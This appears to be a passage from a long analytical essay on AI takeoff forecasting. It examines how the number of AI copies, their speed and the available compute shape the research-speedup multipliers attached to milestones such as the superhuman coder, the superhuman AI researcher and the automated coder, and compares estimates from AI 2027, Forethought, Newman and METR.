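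| 30 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

From the standard SC, with 30 copies at 30 times human speed, doubling the speed raises the multiplier by 15% and doubling the number of copies raises it by 7%. Each tenfold increase in coding labour helps less than the one before. The first multiplies progress by 2.1, the second by 1.8, the third by 1.6 and the fourth by 1.4. A definition with 3 copies at 3 times human speed would therefore describe a very different event from the SC, with a multiplier of 1.8. Raising both numbers from 30 to 100 would change the multiplier much less.

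The returns diminish slowly, however, because an exponent of −0.155 is close to zero. With a ceiling of 20, coding would have to be about 42,000 times as fast for the multiplier to reach 10. An SC's multiplier is far below the ceiling, so extra labour still raises it.

Adding agents may not raise the multiplier enough to justify the chips, though. All the figures so far keep experiment compute fixed while the number of agents changes. In Dean's projection for early 2027, experiments get 14% of the leading company's compute. If a company with an SC doubles its agents from 5% of compute to 10% by taking chips from experiments, the experiments' share drops to 9%. The extra agents alone would have raised the multiplier from 4.3 to 4.6, but with less compute for experiments it falls to 3.7. If the company instead halves its agents and gives those chips to experiments, the multiplier is about 4.4.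 On these assumptions, the multiplier is highest when agents get a little over 3% of compute, so a company with an SC might reasonably choose to run fewer copies than the definition requires.

### Does the slowest step cap the speedup?

Amdahl's law gives a tighter limit than the throughput formula. If coding takes up half of each research cycle and nothing else changes, coding 10 times as fast makes the cycle 1.8 times as fast. Coding 30 times as fast raises that to 1.94, and coding 164 times as fast raises it to 1.99. No number of copies could make the cycle more than twice as fast. On this view, the 30s in the definition have almost no effect on the multiplier.

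In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman applied this reasoning to the whole series of milestones. Besides coding and analysing experiments, improving AI involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. He argued that a speedup in the hundreds or thousands is possible only if nearly all of these activities speed up. In a comment on the post, he imagined 200 activities, 10 of which AI barely helps with. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can never go more than 100 times as fast, less than half the SIAR's multiplier of 250.

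Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. Amdahl's law limits how many experiments a company completes, but they argued that the company could still learn more from each one by choosing its experiments better.

Newman thought this reply was too simple, because AI progress is not just the product of two quantities, and better choices in one activity cannot always make up for delays in another. He also expected good judgement about experiments to arrive well after the ability to run them. This timing matters most for the SC, which does not need unusual research taste and so has to get around the cap in the other ways that Kokotajlo and Lifland listed, such as wasting less compute.

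In another reply, a commenter pointed out that, under the speed condition, an SAR would do even its worst activities 30 times as fast as people do. If AI is no better than people at Newman's 10 difficult activities but works on them 30 times as fast, the cap rises from 100 to 3,000. With a speed requirement of 10, it would be 1,000. More copies would not raise the cap if the activities could not be divided among workers. The commenter still thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high, because compute would limit progress even if no human task did.

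In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew his original objection. He had read "AI researcher" as a job title and assumed that people would still do much of the work. The forecasters meant an AI that could do any task that would otherwise hold up research. Newman responded that such an AI might take longer to build than he had thought. He also still had trouble accepting the larger multipliers, because even minor obstacles in compute, data or unusual tasks would prevent a 2,000-fold speedup.

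His separate article, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, shows what a speedup of that size would involve. Newman uses a figure of 2,500 for the end of the scenario and suggests one way to reach it:

- choose experiments that are 10 times as good
- learn 5 times as much from each
- avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half of them
- use a twenty-fifth of the compute for each

These factors multiply to 2,500 (10 × 5 × 2 × 25). None of them comes simply from doing the same work faster. More copies could contribute to all four, for example by checking code or thinking longer about each choice, but only if more thinking can keep substituting for more chips on that scale.

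Newman also questions the SC's multiplier of 5. If AI did 80% of an engineer's work instantly, the engineer would be 5 times as productive, because a fifth of the work would remain. Research would speed up by less, since it also needs compute and data. Newman concludes that a fivefold speedup in research requires AI to do much more than 80% of the work, or to provide another advantage, such as better research taste.

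Some steps will take time however good the AI is. For example, a company has to train a new AI with a better training method before it benefits from that method. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added this step to its model, which reduced the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

### How well labour can replace compute

The dispute is about what extra labour can achieve with the same chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) in the throughput formula. A σ of zero means labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. Unless σ is at least 1, adding labour alone can raise throughput only up to a limit. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 gives a σ of 0.87, slightly below 1, so the limit applies.

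Small differences in σ have a large effect at the scale of an SC. The table uses the same weights as the earlier calculation (0.629 for compute and 0.371 for labour) and varies only σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 copies at 10 times the speed | 30 copies at 30 times | 100 copies at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 13 |

At a σ of 0.5, 10 copies at 10 times human speed bring the company's multiplier almost to its ceiling, and adding the rest of the workforce makes no visible difference. At a σ of 1, the same increase in copies and speed more than triples the multiplier.

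Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* infers σ from companies' choices and gets two conflicting results. If a company shifts strongly towards compute when labour becomes relatively more expensive, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. But a company may also buy more chips per researcher because its models have grown, and allowing for this moves the estimate from well above 1 to near zero. The study therefore cannot show whether an SC would be close to the ceiling or far below it.

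A very low σ is hard to reconcile with the progress researchers made in the early 2010s, when chips were far scarcer. If they made that progress by adapting their methods to the chips they had, AI workers could adapt too, and σ would be higher over a few years than over a few weeks.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments, not on labour. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can do. If the assumption were literally true, no number of copies at any speed would raise the multiplier above 1. The assumption is partly for convenience, because it makes the effect of a compute slowdown much easier to calculate.

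Compute also matters a lot in the AI Futures Model once AI labour is plentiful. In simulations with a modified version, cutting all of a company's research compute to a tenth makes takeoff about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40% figure implies a 2.5-fold slowdown. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulated cut also applies to training runs and to the chips that run the AI workers. Still, a forecaster who accepted a sixfold slowdown would expect faster workers to achieve much less with fixed compute than the survey rule implies.

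Forethought treats fixed compute as something that slows progress over time. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how many times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total thought put into improving it. The estimate starts at about 1.4, from Epoch AI's data on computer vision. It rises to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It falls to 3 because a company with fixed compute could not keep increasing the number of experiments it runs, and then to 1.7 because past researchers could look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, whereas on fixed hardware those improvements would run out. A final adjustment for diminishing returns lowers it to 1.2, barely above 1, the level at which progress stops accelerating. Forethought's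 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains how better AI researchers speed up progress while improvements that get harder to find slow it down.

Speedups measured in 2026 do little to pin down the value of σ. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* addresses a related question, how well code can substitute for a researcher's other work, and Kwa's 2.8-fold estimate barely changes with the degree of substitution.

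That stability holds only for increases in code of about eightfold. For a hundredfold increase, the same formula gives a researcher who used to spend half their time coding a speedup of 10 if σ is 1 and only 3.8 if σ is 0.5. Forecasters who agree about the effect of AI in 2026 could therefore disagree by a factor of more than two about the speedup from an AI nearer to the SC.

### Forethought's 30 copies at 30 times human speed

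Forethought's forecast starts from an AI deployed under the same conditions as an SAR. For each researcher it employs, a company has 30 AI workers of the same ability that think 30 times as fast. Forethought calls this AI ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". It chose these numbers because "full automation" alone is too vague to determine a speedup, since a company could replace each person with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones.

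Forethought assumes that ASARA would initially make software progress 8 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. The multiplier for the same number of copies at the same speed is therefore 8 in Forethought's forecast and 25 in the other.

The definitions differ mainly in skill. ASARA's copies are as good as the people they replace, while every SAR matches the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this improvement multiplies progress by 2.5, which would raise Forethought's multiplier from 8 to 20. However, their own multiplier of 25 also includes a deduction for lack of diversity. The same deduction would lower Forethought's figure to about 10, so skill does not explain the whole gap.

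The rest comes mostly from caution. Forethought considered several ways to estimate the speedup:

| Method | Speedup in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five researchers about the overall effect | 10 |
| Asking them about separate sources of speedup | 28 |
| Using AI 2027's figures for 30-fold speed and 30-fold copies | 21 |
| A simple economic model | 15 |

The geometric mean of these figures is 17, about twice Forethought's median of 8. Forethought chose the lower number partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived. AI 2027's multiplier of 25 leaves out this effect because it compares progress with and without AI from the same starting point. Part of the gap between 8 and 25 therefore exists because the two numbers measure different things.

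The 21 in the table is AI 2027's speed factor of 7 multiplied by its copy factor of 3. Forethought says the survey behind it found that research would go "40% slower" with a tenth of the compute. That matches the survey's median of 60% of the usual pace, but AI 2027's calculation used 40% of the usual pace. With the survey's median, the speed factor would be 14 and the total 42.

The economic model can test other deployment conditions because it gives speed and copies separate exponents. It weights labour and compute equally and sets σ to 1, so the multiplier scales with speed to the power of 0.5. A parallel penalty of 0.6 lowers the exponent for copies to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Thirty times the speed therefore gives a factor of 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5, and 30 copies give a factor of 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8, for a combined multiplier of about 15. The next table compares this model with the earlier rules.

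| Rule | What AI speeds up | 10 copies at 10 times the speed | 30 at 30 | 100 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey rule | Whole job | 8 | 22 | 64 |
| Forethought's economic model | Whole job | 6.3 | 15 | 40 |
| AI Futures Model, ceiling of 20 | Coding | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Amdahl's law, coding half the work | Coding | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In Forethought's simulation, doubling the initial speedup makes every later stage happen twice as fast. If ASARA had 10 copies at 10 times human speed, each as capable as before, Forethought's economic model would give an initial speedup of 6.3 instead of 15, and every later stage would take about 2.4 times as long. A takeoff that lasted one year under the original definition would then last about 2.4 years.

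### The millions of instances in "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included copies and speed in his description of "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the description from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. The computing resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

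Amodei's conditions differ from the SC's and SAR's in ways that affect any multiplier. He counts instances in total, not per researcher, so the number required doesn't depend on the size of a company's staff. The speed he specifies is for reading and acting, not for finishing tasks, and he notes that the physical world or other software may slow the AI down.

Amodei also assumes much more compute than 5% of a company's chips, because he refers to the resources used for training. In Dean's projection for early 2027, training runs use 30% of the leading company's compute. If 5% can run OpenBrain's 200,000 instances, 30% can run 1.2 million. So even if the models are equally efficient, much of the difference between AI 2027's hundreds of thousands of instances and Amodei's millions may come from the number of chips used to run them.

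Amodei describes powerful AI as running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Going from the bottom of that range to the top quadruples research progress under the survey rule and roughly triples it under Forethought's model. He attaches no multiplier to powerful AI, so his description is compatible with very different rates of progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, the author of the Redwood Research article, tried to turn the description into something that people could check. He proposed that powerful AI should be able to do three kinds of work:

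- It can fully or almost fully automate AI research, advancing it without human help at least about as fast as human labour would.
- It can do nearly all the remote scientific research at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

From Amodei's figures, Greenblatt inferred that there would be enough instances to do a substantial share of remote white-collar work in the United States, perhaps more than a quarter. He did not require a company to have enough chips to automate all of this work at once. His version thus replaces a count of copies and a range of speeds with an amount of work, so a company could pass with fewer instances if they ran faster, or with slower ones if it had more of them.

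Greenblatt's minimum for AI research is much lower than AI 2027's. An AI that replaced all of a company's researchers and only matched their old pace would pass. Two AIs with the same research skill could therefore both pass his test, while only the one cheap and fast enough to meet the deployment conditions would count as an SAR.

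## Whether the multiplier is partly true by definition

An SAR needs many fast copies as well as skill. Whether this makes its multiplier of 25 true by definition depends on what "by definition" means.

### Three senses of "definitional"

In the strictest sense, a claim is definitional if it follows from the words alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the term this way when they write that an SC "definitionally" speeds up coding by a factor of at least 30. Greenblatt makes a similar claim in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a comment thread on Newman's original post. The claim is that if people would have done something in 10 years, and nothing in their environment holds them up, then emulated people who are 10 times as fast can do it in one year.

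None of the multipliers follows from the definitions alone. A sceptic can accept the whole SC definition and still consistently believe that research would go only 1.2 times as fast, because experiments would have to wait for chips. Even for the SIAR, where the forecasters set the required skill at exactly two gaps, they needed a survey to estimate how much a gap adds to the multiplier.

In a looser sense, a number is definitional if it depends on inputs that its author chose. Kwa's 2.8-fold speedup, for example, depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. He assumed half, but 30% would give a speedup of 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3. Someone could correct that guess by timing the researchers. The SC's 30 copies and 30-fold speed, however, are stipulations, which can be unhelpful but not mistaken.

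Once the inputs are fixed, the multiplier is an empirical estimate. If a company ran 30,000 SARs at the required speed, its research could speed up by a factor much higher or lower than 25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI will eventually make discoveries that people could never make without it, which makes the multiplier infinite in some fields. They suggest reading their figure of 1,000,000 for 2035 as a kind of average across fields, with a multiplier of 1,000 in some, more in others, and infinity in the rest. The figure depends heavily on the method of averaging, so it is closer to a convention than to an estimate.

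### An argument in four steps

The charge worth testing concerns the stipulated copies and speed:

1. The definition of the milestone includes deployment conditions as well as an ability condition.
2. The forecasters estimated the multiplier for ability and deployment together.
3. With the same ability, other deployment conditions would give another multiplier.
4. Part of the multiplier therefore reflects a choice of definition.

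The first two steps describe what Kokotajlo and Lifland did, at least for the SAR. They also came close to the third step when they chose a fixed baseline for staff and compute, which removes differences between companies but leaves the 30s, because those are part of the milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland do not draw the conclusion in the fourth step. It is an inference from the published definitions and figures, as are the objections and replies below, except for points credited to named authors.

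### Speed and low cost as abilities

One objection is that ability and deployment are not really separate. Much of software progress is getting the same work out of fewer chips, so a model efficient enough to run in 30,000 copies is a better model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the effective research workforce growing as AI systems get "better and faster" at the work, and treats the two improvements as parts of one process.

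The objection is stronger for models that reason at length, because their performance depends on how much computing they use for each task, so any description of what they can do has to specify that amount. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing to run a model is worth about five times as much computing in its initial training. By that rule, a hundredfold increase would be worth a training run about 25 times as large.

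This shows that a milestone needs some limit on cost, but not what that limit should be. If ability includes efficiency, a model's ability is a curve that gives the quality of its work at each cost and speed. The forecasters chose one point on that curve for their definition, and they could have chosen another.

The definition also depends on the company's chips and projected staff, which are not abilities of the model in any sense.

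### A multiplier guessed without the 30s

The forecasters estimated ability and deployment together for the SAR, whose stepwise calculation has separate factors for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. It is less clear that they did so for the SC, because none of the five guesses behind its multiplier of 5 uses either number.

However, those guesses rest on the assumption that writing code takes "negligible time", which is true only with a large, fast workforce. If coding fills half of each research cycle and AI makes it *c* times as fast, it fills 1/(*c* + 1) of the new, shorter cycle. At Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 100, coding takes up 1% of the cycle. At 10 it takes up 9%, and at 3 it takes up a quarter, which could leave many chips idle while a team waits for its code. Eliminating that wait produces the largest gain on their list.

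The SC's multiplier of 5 therefore depends on coding labour being far more plentiful than it is with human staff, but hardly on whether the definition says 30 or 50, so the objection that the choice of 30 determined the multiplier is weak. The 5 fits a vaguer milestone than the SC, such as "coding is almost free".

### If chips are the limit

Someone who thinks chips are the main constraint on research can deny that changing the number or speed of copies would change the multiplier. As *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* explains, sceptics of a runaway speedup argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of compute. If they are right, a company with 30 fast agents per researcher would gain almost nothing from having 100.

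But a ceiling mainly limits gains close to it. Even if going from 30 copies to 100 adds nothing, going from one human-speed copy per researcher to 30 fast ones may add a lot. A definition that required only human-level deployment would still have a much lower multiplier.

The objection also makes the SAR's 25 harder to defend. If research reaches its limit with a much smaller workforce, the factors of 7 for speed and 3 for copies are probably too large, and so is the 25. If the factors are right, a different choice of copies and speed would have changed the multiplier considerably. The forecasters calculated the 7 by assuming that each further tenfold speedup helps by the same proportion as the last, which is inconsistent with arguing that nearly all of the gain comes from the first few multiples of speed.

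### A later date with a larger multiplier

The forecast as a whole may not depend on the definition, even if the multiplier does. An AI will take longer to meet a stricter definition, but will contribute more to research by the time it does.

The AI Futures Model's formula, with a ceiling of 20, gives a multiplier of about 4.3 for the standard SC and 2.9 for a looser version that needs only 10 copies per researcher at 10 times human speed. The standard version needs nine times as much work from the same chips. If better software alone cuts the compute needed for that work by a factor of 13 each year at the ordinary pace of progress, the standard version arrives about 10 months after the looser one. If AI speeds up progress by between 2.9 and 4.3 times, the gap shrinks to about three months. Two forecasters describing the same company on the same path might therefore make different predictions,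 one of an SC in January 2027 with a multiplier of 2.9 and the other of an SC in April with a multiplier of 4.3.

Newman's *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* is an example of this trade. When he accepted the broader reading of the SAR, he dropped his objection to the speedup but thought the milestones might take longer to reach. Part of the dispute about the multiplier was therefore settled by definition, without new evidence about AI.

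This defence works only if the date and the multiplier come from the same definition of SC. A forecaster who combined the looser SC's date with the stricter SC's multiplier would start the larger speedup three months too early. That is a serious error in a forecast where the median time from SC to SAR is less than four months.

The defence also assumes that forecasters already know the path of AI progress and are only labelling points on it, but in AI 2027 the multiplier assigned to the SC partly determined the path. Lifland and Jurkovic set a multiplier for the present and another for the SC, then filled in the values between them, so the SC's multiplier affected progress before the SC arrived. In their example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 at the SC, and halfway there it should be 1.87. A bug in their code made it 3.06 and shifted the model's median date for the SC by about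 nine months. Using a multiplier that belongs to a different definition of the SC would distort such a forecast in a similar way.

The four-step argument is therefore sound for the SAR's multiplier but much weaker for the SC's. It does not show that the forecast path is just a result of how the milestones are defined, as long as each multiplier is applied only to the date and conditions it was estimated for.

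### Ten brilliant copies and three million mediocre ones

Suppose the imaginary company with 1,000 researchers and 6 million chips trains a model as skilled as the best human AI researcher. The model needs so much compute that 5% of the company's chips can run only ten copies at human speed. Each copy uses 30,000 chips, which would cost $330 million a year at the price Dean projected for 2027.

The model has the skill of an SAR, but it doesn't qualify as an SAR or an SC because the company would need 30,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast. It wouldn't even meet Greenblatt's minimum for automating AI research, since ten researchers cannot replace 1,000.

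The ten copies would make almost no difference as extra workers, but they could do more by choosing experiments for everyone else. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey figure of 3.25 for research taste is adjusted the same way as their figure for overall skill, raising all the company's judgement to the top level would make the company √3.25, or about 1.8, times as fast. The ten copies would probably produce a much smaller speedup, because the company already employs its best researcher and presumably takes that person's advice.

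The model would still be important. Forethought's article on inference calls the number of copies a "key parameter" because it affects how much impact a model has when it is first ready. If the first human-level systems cost more than human labour, safety researchers could study them, and developers could show them to world leaders, before the systems had transformed anything. To become an SAR, this model would have to run 3,000 times as many agents at 30 times the speed, which means getting 90,000 times as much work out of each chip. If costs fell 13-fold a year, that would take almost four and a half years.

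Now suppose the same 300,000 chips run 3 million copies of a mediocre model. Each copy finishes an attempt at a coding task in a hundredth of the time the best engineer would need to complete the task. The company has 100 copies for every agent the SC definition requires. But a copy that fails the task doesn't meet the speed condition, however quickly it works.

Whether the mediocre model can do an SC's work depends on whether a computer can check the results. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and a reliable test can tell which one. The company groups its copies into 30,000 agents of 100 copies each. Each agent can make three rounds of attempts, or 300 in total, in a thirtieth of the engineer's time. If failures are independent, an agent has a 95% chance of finishing the task. On coding tasks like these, the company comes close to having an SC, because Kokotajlo and Lifland let one agent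 use many copies that all try the same task.

Choosing experiments is different, because there is usually no quick way to test whether a choice is good. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, Newman imagines a large number of very fast AIs that choose experiments badly. He thinks they might not be very useful, and that people might still have to choose the experiments. He grants that a company can often trade speed and scale for quality, for example by having copies vote or by generating many answers and picking the best. However, a very high speedup requires this trade to keep working without sharply diminishing returns in nearly all the activities that matter.

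Forethought's article gives a reason to doubt that it would. Using more compute while a model runs helps most on tasks with objectively verifiable answers, such as some mathematics and programming. A million copies with the same bias would vote for the same bad experiment. The company could run all the candidate experiments to find the best one, but that would use up the chips it was trying to save.

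The mediocre model is therefore not an SAR, and it is an SC only if nearly all the coding in AI research comes with good tests. It could still speed up research more than the ten brilliant copies, even though each of its copies is much less able. The multiplier describes a whole workforce at a company with a certain number of chips, so it depends on the copies' skill as well as their number and speed.

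### Where the choice of definition matters

The choice of definition does little harm in a model that tracks ability, price and compute continuously. In the 2026 version of its model, the AI Futures Project estimates how much coding work people and AI agents can do together at each level of capability. The forecasters read the coding uplift from an automated coder off the results rather than setting it themselves, and in the median case it is 32. If they defined the automated coder differently, they would read off a different point on the same curve.

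In the group's simpler model, forecasters instead start with the coding uplift they think an automated coder would provide and extrapolate until AI reaches it, so their choice of uplift affects the date. Kokotajlo estimates that coding uplift was 2 in summer 2026 and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, uplift would reach his figure of 20 in about 21 months and the full model's 32 in about 25.

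The definition also matters when someone quotes a multiplier without its conditions. In their summary table, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the SAR only as faster than the best researcher and cheap enough to run "lots of copies". A reader could easily conclude that AI as good as the best researcher makes research 25 times as fast. By the same forecasters' figures, an AI with that skill would speed up research by only about 20% if it replaced the staff one for one at human speed.

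The milestone's name makes this misreading more likely, since "superhuman AI researcher" describes a worker rather than a workforce. Newman called it "a very bad term" because it suggests a narrower set of skills than the forecasters intended.

Comparisons between forecasts can mislead in the same way. Forethought expects that AI progress, averaged over the year that begins when AI matches top experts in every part of AI research, could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but not 30 times without a major paradigm shift. AI 2027's figure of 25 is the speed of software progress when the SAR arrives, and in the scenario it rises to 250 three months later. Forethought's figures are therefore not a slightly more cautious estimate of the same thing, though they can look like one.

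Dates based on benchmarks have a related problem, because a score shows what an AI can do at whatever cost the testers allowed. To address this, Lifland and Jurkovic required the AI to complete each task in METR's time-horizon measure at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. This requirement didn't change METR's existing results, because METR had spent less on running the AI than a person would have cost. For the RE-Bench research tasks, they also required the AI to cost no more per task than a person.

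Even under these conditions, an AI with a high score might be very far from meeting the SC's requirements. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the example of an AI that scores highly on realistic tasks in a controlled environment, each involving about 500 lines of code and about eight hours of a skilled person's time.

With no limit on cost, the error could be much larger. Suppose a forecaster treats a certain benchmark score as the arrival of the SC, and a company reaches that score by spending 100 times the most an SC could cost per task. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the company would need more than 21 months to bring the same performance within the limit. A forecaster who applied the SC's multiplier from the date of the score would start the speedup almost two years before the company could afford the workforce needed to produce it.

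## Milestones defined by replacing staff or by measured speedup

Forecasters can define a milestone without specifying how many copies of an AI run or how fast. They can compare the AI's output with that of a human staff, however the AI produces it, or they can specify how much the AI must speed up research. The AI Futures Project switched to a comparison with human staff in December 2025, and AI companies use both kinds of test in their safety policies.

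### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

The automated coder (AC) replaced the SC in the group's headline forecast. In the summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes an AC as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". Under the more exact test in the forecasters' model, an AI is an AC if coding would go as fast with the AI running on 5% of the company's compute and no human coders as it would with the human coders and no AI.

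This definition has no figures for copies or speed, so a company could pass with a few very fast agents or many slow ones. Whether it passes still depends on its chips and staff. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 researchers at the imaginary company with 6 million chips write code. Five percent of its compute is 300,000 chips, so the AI can use 500 chips for each coder it replaces. On the same 500 chips, an SC would have to provide 30 agents, each 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much work.

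Five hundred chips for one coder, at $3.39 an hour each, cost nearly $15 million a year, so an AI could pass the exact test while costing far more than the people it replaces. The same AI might fail the looser test, because a company that gave it up would get back 5% of its compute for experiments and might prefer that to firing its coders.

As with the SC, a model can qualify as an AC at one company but not at another. If replacing each coder takes 100 chips, the model qualifies at the imaginary company but not at the rival, which has a tenth of the chips and can spare only 50 per coder.

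The December 2025 model keeps the SC as a later milestone but restates it as a test of output. An SC is now an AI that is as productive on its own as the company's coders would be if they were all as good as the best one, each worked 30 times as fast, and the company had 30 copies of each. Because the two 30s describe an imaginary human staff, they determine how much coding labour an SC must provide but not how many agents it uses or how fast they work. With a parallel penalty of 0.5, a company could match that staff with 120 agents per coder at 15 times human speed. Those agents would pass the restated test but fail the original speed condition, and they would have to do twice as much work in total as the imaginary staff.

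The restatement accounted for little of the shift to later forecast dates. With median settings, the new model predicted the SC in December 2031, about five years after the January 2027 date from the comparable AI 2027 model. The forecasters attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the SC arrives. The rest came from updated estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and a limit on experiment compute that the old model lacked.

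Some of the later milestones also specify an amount of compute. One is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, rather than all of them, using half of the country's AI compute. Whether an AI meets the milestone therefore depends partly on how much AI compute the country has.

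### How matching the staff can mean 32 times as much coding

To pass the AC test, the AI alone only has to match the human coders. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, coding uplift at the AC is 32, far more than the factor of 2 that would come from adding the AI's output to an equal output from the human coders.

The difference arises because AI is much better at some coding tasks than at others. Suppose coding consists of 100 kinds of task, each taking up 1% of the coders' time, and a finished program needs all of them. The AI does 97 kinds almost instantly, but it is so bad at the other three that it needs nearly all of its chips to do them as fast as the human staff.

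- With people alone, all 100 kinds of task get done at the normal pace, which counts as 1.
- With AI alone, 97 kinds go very quickly, but programs have to wait for the other three, so coding as a whole also goes at a pace of 1. The AI just passes the AC test.
- With both, the AI takes the 97 kinds and all the coders move to the remaining three. Those used to take up 3% of their time, so they now get done 33 times as fast. The AI's own work on them adds 1, for a total of 34.

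If the company in this example gave up either its coders or its AI, its pace of coding would fall from 34 to 1. Human coders can therefore still be extremely valuable when an AI has only just become an "automated coder".

The uplift depends on how uneven the AI's abilities are. The same calculation would give 11 if the AI were bad at ten of the 100 kinds of task, and only 2 if it were equally good at all of them. Unlike the example, the forecasters' model lets extra work on one task make up slightly for a shortage of another, and it assumes that AI gets steadily more efficient at each task after first learning to do it. The figure of 32 therefore depends on the settings they chose for how coding tasks vary in difficulty.

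For their simpler model, the forecasters lower the figure to 20. They expect the true uplift to be a little lower because AI can take over some tasks that it does less efficiently than people, which the full model doesn't account for.

It is unclear whether the 32 measures parallel labour or serial speed. The 34 in the example measures parallel labour, meaning that the company gets as much done as if it had 34 times as many coders. With a parallel penalty of 0.5, that is equivalent to coders working only √34, or about 5.8, times as fast. The forecasters derive coding uplift from "aggregate coding labor", which in the December model is the total before the parallel penalty applies, so the 32 is probably parallel as well. But they also describe uplift as the speedup that AI gives to engineers, which suggests serial speed. With the same penalty, a serial uplift of 32 would be equivalent to having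 about 1,000 times as many coders.

With research taste unchanged and a ceiling of 20, the throughput formula gives a progress multiplier of just under 3 if the 32 is serial and 1.8 if it is parallel. Both are well below the SC's 5, as they should be for a weaker milestone.

### Estimating coding uplift in 2026

Coding uplift also helps set the date of the AC. The December 2025 model relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an AC. In the summer update, the AI Futures forecasters instead fit the model to estimates of today's coding uplift and of how quickly the amount above 1 is doubling. The fitted model then gives the level of capability at which AI alone would equal the human staff. The forecasters also use time horizons and AI companies' revenue as alternative guides. The three methods gave similar dates, though the forecasters acknowledge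 that they could have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

Today's uplift matters much more than the uplift at the AC. The table shows results from the simple version of the model for several starting points, using Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months.

| Coding uplift in summer 2026 | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Months until uplift reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|
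| 1.04 | 44 | 48 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 |

Using 32 instead of 20 adds about three and a half months in every row, but uncertainty about today's uplift could make a difference of more than two years.

The two lowest starting points come from experiments by METR (2026) on experienced open-source developers. For each task a developer planned to do, the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI, then compared how long the tasks took. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second experiment began that August and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the original study and 4% less for new recruits, which are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both of these later estimates are consistent with no effect, since their confidence intervals run from a large saving to tasks taking 9% longer.

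METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the people who expected the most from it were less likely to take part. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

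Surveys of AI company staff give much higher figures. The AI Futures forecasters cite internal surveys at Anthropic in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew 12-fold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. However, the 1.25 is the median among 30 people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

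Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The reviewers cited the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If staff exaggerate by a constant amount, this would affect the estimate of today's uplift more than the estimate of its growth rate, so Kokotajlo still gives the surveys some weight when estimating the doubling time. His longer figure of five months partly reflects the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

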